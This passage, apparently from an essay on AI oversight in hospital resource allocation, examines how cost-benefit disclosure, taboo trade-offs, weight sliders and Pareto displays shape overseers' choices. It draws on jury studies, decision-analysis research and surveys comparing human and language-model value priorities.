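| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of why such studies are useful | 76% | $1 million |

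US road-safety regulators used the $3 million figure at the time. At that value, ten lives are worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign, so the company had made the choice that the government's own method recommended, yet it still faced the largest awards. At the $9.1 million that the US Department of Transportation was using by 2015, the same ten lives would be worth $91 million, more than twice the cost of the redesign.

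Most participants wanted to punish the company whether or not it had done an analysis, and the analysis mainly changed the amount. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, a number that people start from when they choose their own, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it. Anchoring could explain much of the rise from $3.5 million to $10 million. It explains the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million less well, because participants in every version of the first study had read the $800,000 figure.

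Another explanation is that the analysis showed what the company knew. In the version without an analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant. A company that has put a value on the expected deaths cannot say that. Jurors in an earlier case against GM, over a truck's fuel tank, kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". The version with an unused analysis also supports this explanation, because the engineer's calculation played no part in the design, yet the median award was still three times as high as when there was no analysis. A clearer test would include a company that knew ten people would die and decided without putting a value on their lives.

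Whether the jurors made a mistake depends on which explanation is right. Viscusi thinks that, after an accident, people compare a dead victim with the small cost of making one car safer and overlook the millions of cars that never crash, which he calls a form of hindsight bias. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replies that hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Every participant knew the outcome, and Viscusi does not show that those who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely than the others did. MacCoun suggests that the results may instead reflect a clash of values between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice. If so, some jurors might stand by their awards after reflection, and by the standard of calibrated approval those awards would not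 be errors.

### Why an overseer might prefer to write nothing down

Whatever the jurors' reasons, a company's lawyer could take the table as a reason to avoid an analysis, because the typical award without one was among the lowest. An overseer at the hospital might reason the same way and leave the weight given to the gap in access out of the minutes.

Viscusi argues that carmakers did learn this lesson. During the 1970s and 1980s, the large American companies made detailed studies of cost and safety, and plaintiffs' lawyers later used them in court. In 2014, GM recalled millions of cars after a faulty ignition switch had caused at least 13 deaths. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". Staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting that somebody should act while knowing that nobody would. In the "GM salute", they folded their arms and pointed at other people.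 The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the failure mentioned no study weighing the switch's safety against its cost.

The sequence fits Viscusi's argument but does not prove it. A company with a dangerous part has reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to how juries treat cost-benefit analysis. Juries also punished companies for more than making the calculation. In the case where a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over a six-year-old's death, the family's lawyers accused the company of concealing a defective door latch as well as calculating what a repair would cost. Keeping quiet can therefore also lead to a large verdict if someone later finds out what the company knew.

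Software that adds several values into one score must weight them, but the overseer of an AI system can avoid choosing the weights. The hospital could buy a system that learns the weights implied by past decisions, or it could tell the vendor to maximise lives and never mention access. Fear of blame therefore gives overseers a reason to prefer systems whose trade-offs nobody has stated, and these are the hardest systems for anyone else to check.

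### Calling the trade-off something else

Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials who can't avoid a decision can still try to control how people see it. Officials may leave sensitive choices to committees that hardly anyone has heard of. They may appeal to values that everyone shares, for example by declaring that a safety agency would never put a price on life, although the agency must decide how much safety is worth. If an opponent exposes the trade-off, they may delay the decision or pass it to someone else. The opponent has the easier job, because a party out of power can call the government callous without saying what it would give up instead. Fiske and Tetlock conclude that reasoning honestly and openly about a trade-off is probably the least effective way to avoid censure.

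That may be too gloomy for some audiences. According to a summary of Tetlock's work on political rhetoric (Econlib, 2005), people who talk openly about complex trade-offs have an advantage with deeply ambivalent listeners. Someone who wants both equal access and as many survivors as possible may be relieved to hear an official admit that the hospital can't fully achieve both.

A subtler method is to redescribe a taboo trade-off as routine or tragic. Tetlock found that this is often enough to win acceptance. *The Price of Friendship*, by the marketing scholar Gita Johar, describes and criticises four experiments that McGraw and Tetlock ran in 2005. In one, about a request between roommates, participants found an open offer of payment more confusing than a disguised one, and only the disguised offer was more acceptable than a proposal to trade favours. Another concerned major donors to President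 Clinton's campaign who had spent nights in the White House's Lincoln Bedroom. Describing the invitations as favours between friends reduced outrage, except among people who already disliked Clinton.

Johar points out that these were reactions to short written stories. In real life, people who get a surprising offer ask why someone is making it, and what they conclude may matter more than the wording. She also doubts that people are as strict in practice. When the offer crossed the boundaries of a relationship, many participants in the first experiment said that a man should refuse to sell a pen with sentimental value at any price, yet people regularly sell such things on eBay.

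Describing a decision in more appealing terms works less well when the audience is suspicious. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, studied churches and drug companies, which many people expect to put the community first. In their first experiment, 32 students rated marketing strategies for either a church or a credit union. Hiring consultants to rebrand the organisation scored 5.53 for acceptability at the credit union and 3.47 at the church, while free child care scored about the same at both (5.67 and 5.82). In later experiments, justifications that appealed to the community reduced people's distress at commercial tactics. These justifications worked less well on people who were alert to attempts at persuasion, and for those people a plainly commercial justification worked better than it otherwise would. A hospital that publishes its weights will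 attract journalists and patients' lawyers, who are highly alert to persuasion, so it may be safer giving the true reason than a more appealing one.

Redescription can also sway the person who decides. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that taboos against certain weapons can stop constraining an individual leader when they conflict with other norms, and uses General George Marshall as a case. An overseer who comes to see a budget cut as a choice between two groups of patients may approve a cut they would have refused as a choice between patients and money. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether there really is a second group of patients.

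### When the new description is true

Suppose a hospital could save $1 million a year by offering fewer transplants, but two people would die as a result. A chart of lives against dollars would make this policy look taboo. If the hospital has committed the savings to dialysis that will keep five other people alive, a chart of transplant patients against dialysis patients is accurate and arguably better, because it shows who benefits. An overseer who was appalled by the first chart but approves the policy after seeing the second has learned something relevant.

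If the money goes into the general budget instead, the hospital could spend it on a new car park rather than dialysis, and the second chart would then describe a choice that nobody made. Before accepting a tragic description, an overseer should ask where the money is going and what would stop the hospital from spending it elsewhere. The figure of five lives also needs as much evidence as the figure of two. If only half the money is committed to dialysis, the chart should show the other half in dollars.

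McGraw and colleagues mention a case where these questions would have been useful. Abbott Laboratories raised the price of one drug by 400% to steer patients towards its new HIV drug, and doctors called for a boycott. If the company had said that the increase would pay for research to save future patients, it would have turned a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. But this would have misled people about the purpose of the increase unless the company had committed the revenue to research.

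The explanation in Viscusi's sequel also changed how the choice was described. Participants read that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that in this case the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives at less cost. This made the choice less like trading lives for money and more like trading some lives for others. The explanation also described a company that had done more for safety, and part of the fall in awards may have been a reasonable response to that. The result therefore doesn't show that a good explanation would protect a company that had made no other improvements.

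### What a written rate lets other people do

The document that helped to condemn GM in the Malibu case also allowed outsiders to show what was wrong with its reasoning. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. According to the plaintiffs, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car and removed the risk, so it failed Ivey's test. Viscusi repeated the calculation with a value of $7 million per life, a typical estimate from around the time of the trial. For 55 deaths and five million cars a year, the benefit is

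55 × $7,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $77 per car,

about nine times the cost of moving the tank. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ivey, because the $7 million is in the dollars of 2000 and consumer prices had roughly quadrupled since 1973. But even a quarter of $77 is more than twice $8.59.

One Malibu juror objected that "we're just like numbers, I feel, to them". The calculation instead supports the objection that the company used the wrong number. On that view, the jury had grounds to blame GM for its design but not for doing the analysis, and the case is a poor example of people punishing sound reasoning. Nobody could have shown that Ivey's conclusion depended on his figure if he hadn't stated it.

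A dated record of weights can also reveal inconsistency. Suppose the hospital sets the weight on the gap at 1 in March and cuts it to 0.5 in June, which changes the best rule from B to A. The hospital might have cut the weight because it had better evidence about what patients want, or because it was reacting to one newspaper story about a death. The board can ask which only if it can see that the weight changed.

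Records also help to assign responsibility, which sometimes benefits the overseer. If B turns out to leave a gap of 13 points, the record can show that the overseer chose a weight of 1 and that the vendor supplied the wrong gap. Without the record, the overseer may be blamed for the vendor's error. Overseers therefore have a reason to keep a record if they expect a fair review of the process, and a reason not to if they expect the board to look only for someone to punish.

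### Publicity, protection and private deliberation

Publishing weights makes overseers answerable for them, which gives overseers a motive to evade. Viscusi's remedy is to give companies legal protection. A company that used the federal government's method and the government's value for a life could cite the analysis in its own defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it separately. The protection would not apply if the company rejected a safety measure that the analysis showed was worth its cost. Companies might also file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for review.

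This would remove much of the penalty for calculating, but victims' families would lose evidence, and the company would decide when a jury could see it. Disputes about the rate would also move from the courtroom to the regulator. In the hospital's case, that might be tolerable if the regulator published the rate and let patients challenge it. Otherwise, the overseer would be protected from the people with the most reason to object.

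A hospital could instead publish its reasons together with its weights. Viscusi's follow-up offers some support for this, since the median award was no larger with an explained analysis than with no analysis. Telling people how to judge seems less promising. In the second experiment described in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Published reasons need to state what the rule achieves and for whom, in terms that a hostile reader could check.

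Another option is to change who judges. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary citizens and were less inclined to demand zero risk. MacCoun doubts that judges are less prone to hindsight bias, which at least two other studies have found in them. He adds that such comparisons test jurors individually, although groups are somewhat less susceptible. An expert panel might well react more calmly to a chart of lives against money, but that could also be because its members hold different values from the patients.

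Private deliberation can let overseers think through a decision before they have to defend it in public. Fiske and Tetlock note that political parties that expect to alternate in power often hand painful choices to bodies that work out of public view. The US Congress, for example, created a commission to decide which military bases to close because elected members found it hard to impose the losses themselves. Such bodies can make decisions that a legislature would put off indefinitely, but they do so by escaping direct accountability.

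For groups like these, Fiske and Tetlock propose rules for discussion. Members should treat anger at a trade-off as legitimate instead of dismissing it as bias. Each member should also devise a solution based on each of the four kinds of relationship. For a shortage of organs, these might be an appeal to common humanity, a law requiring donation, a rule that only willing donors can receive organs, and a market. The method is untested, but it would at least force a committee to look beyond the options a vendor put on the screen.

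Overseers who deliberate in private and disclose afterwards remain more accountable than a closed commission. The hospital's overseers could study the front and argue about weights in private, knowing from the start that they would have to publish the chosen weight, their reasons and the rules they rejected. Research on audiences gives this sequence some support, provided the overseers learn of the disclosure before they see the evidence and cannot predict what readers will want. Deliberating in private also lets them change their minds before they have a public position to defend. The minutes of who said what could stay private, and anyone could still contest the chosen weight.

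Disclosure afterwards would not prevent evasion by itself. Tetlock and Boettger's participants expected to answer for their decisions in public, and that expectation made them want to delay. The arrangement therefore needs a deadline, and overseers should have to justify any referral to another body as a decision. The display can help by including delay as an option. If the hospital currently uses rule D, a point labelled "keep the present rule for another year" would show that waiting saves five fewer lives than switching to B and leaves a gap two points wider.

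## What a weight slider measures

A hospital board that makes its overseer publish a weight needs to know what the number means. A slider could show an exchange rate directly, as lives per point of the access gap, but sliders often show percentages instead, such as 50% for lives and 50% for equal access. The software converts these percentages into an exchange rate using the range of each value, the distance between its worst and best levels among the options on the screen. An overseer who doesn't know the ranges can't tell how many lives a 50/50 setting trades for each point of the gap.

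### How an option nobody wants can change the winner

Across the hospital's rules A to E, lives saved range from 90 to 100 a year, and the gap in access ranges from 12 points down to 2. The software scores the worst level of each value as 0 and the best as 1, multiplies each score by its slider's percentage, and adds the results. With both sliders at 50%, saving one more life raises the total by 0.05, and so does closing the gap by one point. This setting therefore treats one life as equal to one point of the gap, and rule B scores highest, as it did at a weight of 1.

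Suppose the vendor adds rule F, which saves 99 lives and leaves a gap of 42 points. A dominates F, so no sensible overseer would pick F. But adding F widens the range of the gap from 10 points to 40. Saving one more life still adds 0.05 to the score, while closing the gap by one point now adds only 0.0125.

| Rule | Lives saved a year | Gap in access (points) | Score at 50/50, rules A–E | Score at 50/50, rules A–F |
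|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| B | 96 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 90 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 91 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| E | 92 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| F | 99 | 42 | – | 0.45 |

The overseer has not touched the sliders, yet a point of gap now counts for a quarter of a life, and A has replaced B as the winner. The general formula is

lives per point of gap = (weight on access ÷ weight on lives) × (range of lives ÷ range of gap)

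To keep the rate at one life per point, the overseer would have to move the sliders to 20% for lives and 80% for access. Moving them only halfway, to 35% and 65%, would leave A ranked first, because B now ranks first only if the weight on access is between about 73% and 86%.

A vendor might include F to show what happens without any safeguard for access, or to steer the hospital towards A. The minutes would record "50/50" in both cases. Deleting dominated options before rescaling would remove F, but not a rule that saved 101 lives and left a gap of 42 points, because no other rule dominates it.

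### Whether people allow for the range

An overseer could correct for the new range, but *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people correct too little. Its index of adjustment is 1 when someone adjusts the weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews that work and seven other studies. It gives an average index for two of the studies, 0.34 in both, and reports that several others found little or no adjustment.

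People may set weights by how much they care about an attribute in general, while the software needs weights that reflect how much the options differ. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. In five, the range of the options made no difference to the weights. It mattered a good deal in the sixth, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. When people already have a sense of what counts as a large difference, they seem to rely on it and ignore the options in front of them. Stewart and Ely, who studied pollution control, suspected that the weights they collected expressed general attitudes instead of specific trade-offs.

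An overseer who says that equal access matters as much as saving lives has told the board something useful about their general priorities. The mistake comes when the software turns that statement into a weight, multiplies it by whatever range the vendor's options happen to cover, and reports the result as the overseer's preference.

### Swing weighting and fixed scales

Swing weighting is the standard remedy. The overseer imagines a rule with the worst level of every value, which for rules A to F would save 90 lives and leave a gap of 42 points. They choose the value they would most like to move from its worst level to its best, give that change a score of 100, and score the other change relative to it. An overseer who thinks closing the gap by one point is worth as much as saving one life would give 100 to closing it by 40 points and 25 to saving ten more lives. The software converts these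 scores to weights of 80% and 20%, and B wins again.

The method helps, but people still adjust too little for the range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. When people rated the importance of each value directly, the range had no reliable effect on their answers. It affected their answers to swing questions and trade-off questions (how much of one value would make up for a loss of another), but less than it should have. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

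A partial correction is enough for some sets of options but not for others. In Monat's example, a car buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive, an Accord, is the best on everything except price, and the cheapest, a Cavalier, is the worst or tied for worst. If the software spreads the $200 price difference across the whole scale, the Cavalier wins easily. With a full correction for the range, the weight on price falls to 18% and the Accord wins. With a correction as large as the one Fischer found for swing weighting, the weight on price is 51%, and the Cavalier still scores higher than the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

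Monat therefore prefers a fixed scale, whose ends come from the decision-maker's experience of what is very good and very bad. On such a scale, adding F would change nothing. But the ends of the scale still determine the exchange rate. If the hospital fixed them at 80 and 110 lives and at 0 and 50 points of gap, a 50/50 setting would mean 0.6 lives per point, and A would win from the start. A fixed scale keeps the meaning of a setting stable, but somebody still has to check that it is the meaning they intended. The simplest way is to print the exchange rate beside the slider and warn the overseer whenever it changes.

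The order and starting point of the questions also affect the answers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 participants to weigh three features of an apartment. The weights differed depending on whether the questions compared the other features with the most important one or the least important one. Using both comparisons reduced the bias. Sun and colleagues also describe a 1997 study of production scheduling by Buchanan and Corner, in which people's final decisions depended on where the software started them, but not when they could explore the options freely. If a slider opens at 50/50, an overseer in a hurry may not move it far from there.

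### Splitting one value into several

The result also depends on how many sliders each value gets. Suppose the designer replaces the hospital's single slider for equal access with three, for gaps by sex, income and region. If the overseer leaves all four sliders equal, lives get 25% of the weight and access gets 75%. If the three gaps are the same size and cover the same range as the old one, the exchange rate for rules A to E rises from one life per point to three lives per point, and C wins. If the designer instead split lives into deaths before treatment and deaths after it, the result would shift towards A.

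Few overseers would leave every slider where it started, but experiments suggest they would not fully correct for the split. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weigh three objectives described with between three and six measures. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, report that in earlier experiments the bias persisted even after researchers told people to avoid it.

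One explanation is that people begin with equal weights and adjust too little. The correction proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* assumes this. But *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that splitting a value can lower its weight as well as raise it, which this explanation doesn't account for. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real decisions about energy and the environment and found no general tendency towards equal weights, although how analysts grouped the objectives seemed to affect the results.

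Averaging a group's answers can also make their weights look more equal than they are. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages drift towards equality even when individuals don't weigh things equally. If half the hospital's board put 90% on lives and the other half put 90% on access, the average would be 50/50, a setting that none of them chose. A board that sets its slider by averaging its members' answers should look at each answer first.

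The designer could ask for weights in stages, first dividing 100% between lives and access and then dividing the share for access among the three gaps. This stops the number of gaps from inflating the total for access. But Marttunen and colleagues note that people avoid giving very high or very low weights to the main objectives, so a measure that is the only one under its objective tends to get more weight than one that shares its objective with several others. The designer should try more than one grouping and tell the overseer if the top-ranked option changes.

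### Choosing a rule and setting a weight

Even with fixed ranges and sensible groupings, people give different weights depending on how they answer. In a matching task, they fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good, while in a choice task they pick one. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the value they consider most important when they choose than when they match.

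*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on decisions much like an overseer's. In the survey, 1,217 Swedish adults compared two treatments for about 1,000 cancer patients. One cost 1,000,000 kronor per patient, and 1% of patients would die from it. No one would die from the other, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1,200,000 kronor, for example, would be paying an extra 200,000 per patient to remove a 1% risk of death, or 20 million kronor for each life saved. Later in the survey, participants chose between the same treatments with their own figure filled in.

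Ninety percent of participants chose the safer treatment, whereas one might expect about half to do so if the two treatments really were equally attractive. In a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis, 94% chose the safer one. Among 126 international experts on setting health priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%, so expertise reduced the effect only slightly.

Persson and colleagues conclude that people neglect what else the money could buy, but a milder reading is possible. Someone who finds two treatments equally good can pick the safer one as a tiebreaker without being inconsistent, and if everyone breaks ties that way, almost everyone will choose safety. The experiment doesn't show whether safety was a tiebreaker or a strong preference, because participants didn't have to say how much more expensive the safer treatment could become before they would switch. Many answers were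 also unusable, because only 660 of the 1,217 participants gave a cancer figure above 1,000,000 kronor. The researchers think most of the others were protesting against the question.

A slider seems to fall between choosing and matching. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important value more often when choosing than when matching, with rating scales in between. An overseer who puts lives first might therefore set a slider at one life per point, which makes rules A and C equal, and still pick A every time from a list.

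Neither answer is automatically right. The overseer may have chosen the rule because saving lives is easy to defend, and may have set the slider to a number they had barely thought about. By the standard of calibrated approval, the right answer is the one the overseer would keep after seeing both. An interface can help by asking for a weight and a choice of rule separately, then pointing out any conflict between them before approval.

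### Controls that please people without doing much

Overseers may like having a slider whatever it measures. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. This willingness can be useful, since people who reject an imperfect algorithm often do worse on their own, but it would also make overseers more likely to approve a bad allocation rule.

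In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with controls that in some cases did not work. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

A news feed is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what it would have contained at another setting. An allocation system can be just as hard to check if the overseer sees only a stream of individual decisions. Even with a working slider, an overseer could move the weight from 0.8 to 1.3, feel they had strengthened protection for equal access, and still approve B.

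Both experiments involved lower stakes than allocating organs, and a hospital overseer might be more careful. Still, high approval after the hospital adds a slider is poor evidence that the slider improved oversight. A better test would be whether overseers can say which rule the slider has selected and what would have to change for it to select a different one.

### The same question in reverse order

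If weights reflect considered values, people should give roughly the same ones when asked twice. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,789 US adults for *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* and analysed the answers of 1,649. Participants chose how an AI system should act when two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) conflicted. In one scenario, a user with little in savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The AI can talk through the consequences first, which counts as helpfulness, or just write the letter, which counts as autonomy.

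Each of the ten possible pairs of values appeared twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. On average, people gave the same answer both times for 79.3% of the pairs. Random answers would match half the time, so a person who had firm views on about 59% of the pairs and answered the rest at random would also average 79.3%. Both answers came from a single session of about 14 minutes, so the figure doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a month later.

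Mitic and colleagues argue that people answered inconsistently because they were indifferent between the options, not because they were careless. People took nine seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, and contradictions were more common in scenarios that took longer to answer. Their explanation seems plausible, and it is another reason to let overseers mark a range of acceptable weights.

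The study calculates a person's weight on autonomy as the share of their consistent choices, across ten scenarios, that favoured autonomy over other values. This doesn't measure how much safety the person would give up for autonomy. Participants favoured autonomy in 54% of choices when little was at risk and 46% when more was, so the same people could have had different weights with another set of scenarios.

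The format also limits the weights. Each value appears in only four of the ten pairs, so somebody who answers every pair consistently can't give any value more than 40%. Mitic and colleagues ran the same test on 23 AI models and report that none gave a majority of its weight to any one value. The highest weight was 39.4%, for safety, which is close to the most the test allows a consistent model. Their comparison of which value comes first is more informative. In it, 37% of participants put helpfulness or autonomy first, and none of the models did.

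### A penalty that no slider has room for

A slider gives every extra life the same weight. Experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest that some people also react to the kind of exchange, whatever its size. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) asked 708 Dutch adults to choose 14 times between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die. They then fitted two models to the choices. The usual one scores each policy by a weighted sum of deaths and premiums, much like the hospital's score. The second also subtracts a penalty if a policy has more deaths and a lower premium than the alternative, and this penalty is the same for one extra death as for thousands.

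Under the usual model, people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. Under the model with penalties, which fitted the choices significantly better, they would pay only €0.57. But they would also pay €20.26 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums below their present level at the cost of more deaths, and €9.23 to avoid one that raised premiums by less than the alternative but let more people die. At €0.57 per 1,000 lives, the larger penalty is equivalent to about 35,000 deaths.

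If the second model is right, the usual model's €1.98 combines what people would pay for each additional thousand lives with their distaste for accepting more deaths to save money. A slider set at €1.98 would then overvalue lives in comparisons where no one finds the trade-off offensive. It would also fail to predict the sudden drop in support when a policy shifts from spending more to cutting premiums.

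The averages hide large differences. The researchers sorted participants statistically into three groups according to how they chose.

| Share of participants | Would pay to save 1,000 lives (€ a month) | Would pay to avoid a premium cut that costs lives (€ a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.17 | 6.84 |
| 31% | 2.98 | 38.29 |
| 52% | 0.43 | 16.91 |

Compared with the largest group, the group with the strongest aversion to taboo trade-offs was less likely to be religious and more likely to think that society must care for the vulnerable, so a sacred value need not have a religious source. The model could find aversion in a group but not attraction, which skews the results for these groups. If a group seemed significantly attracted to taboo trade-offs, the researchers treated this as noise or inattention and set the penalty to zero.

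The result was also much weaker in a second experiment, about paying higher premiums to make more donated organs usable. Its 691 participants showed no sign of a penalty on average. The penalty appeared in only one of four groups, which contained 16% of participants, and passed only a lenient test of significance there. Smeele and colleagues suggest that organ transplantation may engage everyone's morals so strongly that the specific aversion doesn't stand out. The penalty may instead depend on details of the insurance experiment. Until someone repeats the insurance experiment, it is safest for designers to check for such jumps before assuming that one rate fits all cases.

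### What a short warning does to the weights

Nobody in these experiments had to pay, and people may exaggerate their generosity when it costs nothing. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a warning changed the answers of 651 participants from the organ experiment. Before choosing, some participants read a "cheap talk" script, which explained that people often overstate what they would pay and asked them to think about what else they could do with the money. Others read the script and answered a question about it, and the rest did not see the script.

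Without the script, people would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. The script alone reduced this by €0.93 and the script with the question by €1.33, so a short text cut what people would pay to save lives by roughly a quarter to a third. The amount they would pay for a better quality of life after a transplant hardly changed, and neither did their average aversion to taboo trade-offs, which was already close to zero.

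Religious participants who had not read the script would pay €6.69 a month more than non-religious ones to avoid a taboo trade-off. The difference shrank to €1.94 with the script and €1.33 with the follow-up question, and it changed direction, so that non-religious participants became slightly more averse than religious ones. Smeele and colleagues interpret this as religious people taking costs into account while others stayed much the same, but their estimates imply that religious participants became less averse and non-religious participants more averse by similar amounts. It is hard to see why a reminder about money would make non-religious people more reluctant to trade lives for it, so this part of the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

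The effect on the price of a life is easier to apply. If a hospital asks overseers for weights without mentioning what else the money could buy, they may value a life more highly than they would after a moment's thought. The request should include a specific reminder, for instance that each €1 million spent on transplants could instead pay for a stated number of dialysis places.

### What patients gain from stating their values

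The best controlled evidence that asking people for their values improves decisions comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets or programs that explain treatment options. Some include an exercise in which patients rate or trade off what matters to them, such as living longer and avoiding side effects. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman et al., 2021) combined the results of studies that compared decision support with and without such exercises. Patients who did the exercises were somewhat less likely to make choices that went against their stated values, and they felt less conflicted about deciding.

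The first of these results is close to calibrated approval, and it counts against the view that asking for weights only creates confusion. But a patient choosing a treatment is the authority on what they want and will live with the consequences, whereas the hospital's overseer is choosing for other people. A rule could match the overseer's values perfectly and still be wrong for the hospital if the board has told the overseer to follow the board's values, or if patients care about something the overseer has overlooked.

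Patients also make a single decision about their own body, while an overseer approves a rule that applies to thousands of cases and must justify it to people who disagree. A small error in the weight can repeat every day. An exercise that makes a patient feel less torn does some good even if the choice stays the same, but feeling less torn may be a warning sign for an overseer, because some of these choices ought to be uncomfortable.

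An overseer could borrow the method by having a representative group of patients do the exercise and using their answers to choose a range of weights. The overseer would need to explain how the hospital combined the answers and, if it departed from them, why. This would test the weights against the values of the people the rule affects, which a slider alone can't do.

### Sliders for language models

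When a hospital raises the weight on access, the software recalculates a sum, and anyone can check the result. A slider for a language model's values is harder to get right. Developers can change the model's behaviour through instructions or training, but a label such as "autonomy" covers many kinds of behaviour, and changing one may not change the others.

The study by Mitic and colleagues shows how this could mislead an overseer. They tested successive versions of models from six developers, without any special instructions. In the newest version of xAI's Grok, autonomy won far more often than in the oldest. Almost all of the increase came from high-stakes scenarios, where autonomy won in none of the old version's 41 consistent answers and in 15 of the new version's 37. In low-stakes scenarios, such as the resignation letter, it won in 11 of 36 for the old version and 12 of 36 for the new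 one. Someone who turned up "autonomy" to get fewer lectures about resignation letters would not want this change.

The method used to compare these versions could also test a slider. A hospital could run each scenario at several settings, reword it, reverse the order of the options and count how often each value wins. Mitic and colleagues asked every model 420 questions, using 21 wordings of each of ten scenarios, with the options in both orders. The hospital's results would show whether autonomy wins more often as its slider goes up, whether this holds at both high and low stakes, and which other values win less often. Because the weights add up to 100%, raising one must lower at least one other, and the slider's label doesn't show which.

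The scenarios should come from the work the system will do. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's exchange rates changed when it moved from bare questions to tasks such as writing a news article, so a slider that works as labelled in a questionnaire may not work that way when the model ranks patients. An overseer should ask for results on realistic patient records at each setting, and treat the slider as untested without them.

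## How seeing a Pareto front changes choice, understanding and trust

A weight slider shows an overseer one rule at a time, whereas a Pareto front shows several together. People often judge an option by what appears beside it, so whoever decides which rules to plot can affect which one the overseer picks. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments that didn't involve algorithms. In other studies, researchers showed people an algorithm's trade-offs and measured what they understood, what they chose and how much they trusted the algorithm afterwards.

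### When one of the options does no harm

In an online study, participants considered a government official's choice between two plans to feed hungry families. For one group, the first plan fed 100 families and left the rainforest alone, while the second fed 500 but destroyed an acre of it. In this group, 46.1% chose to feed 500. Another group saw the same plans, except that feeding 100 families destroyed one acre and feeding 500 destroyed two. The second plan still fed 400 more families and destroyed one more acre than the first, but 78.4% of this group chose it.

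*Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) reports this study and five similar ones, with 2,152 participants in total. The studies separate the wish to do no harm from the wish to keep harm small. In one version of each choice, participants could avoid harm by accepting a smaller benefit, while in the other, every option caused some harm. The table shows the share who chose more harm for more benefit.

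| Harm and benefit | A harmless option exists | Every option does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying rainforest to feed families | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Withdrawing life support to fund cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% |
| Donating to the opposing party so that one's own gets more | 35.1% | 67.5% |
| Damaging the ozone layer to feed children | 21.6% | 61.5% |
| Pushing people in front of a trolley to save others | 25.5% | 38.6% or 59.3% |
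| Destroying rainforest to build water-treatment plants (people with a protected value only) | 42.0% | 67.1% |

The donations were real for whoever won a raffle, so the pattern is not limited to imaginary harms.

In the life-support study, participants played a doctor. Some could withdraw life support from a dying child to save $60,000 for cancer research, and most left it on. Others had to withdraw it either from one child, saving $800, or from two, saving $50,000. Most chose two, although withdrawing it from the second child saved only another $49,200, less than the $60,000 that most of the first group had refused.

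Berman and Kupor think people who must break a moral rule want the violation to be worth it, much as people spend more money to justify what they have already spent. In the ozone study, participants with a harmless option said they mainly wanted to do as little harm as possible, while those without one said they cared more about getting enough benefit from the harm. They gave these reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

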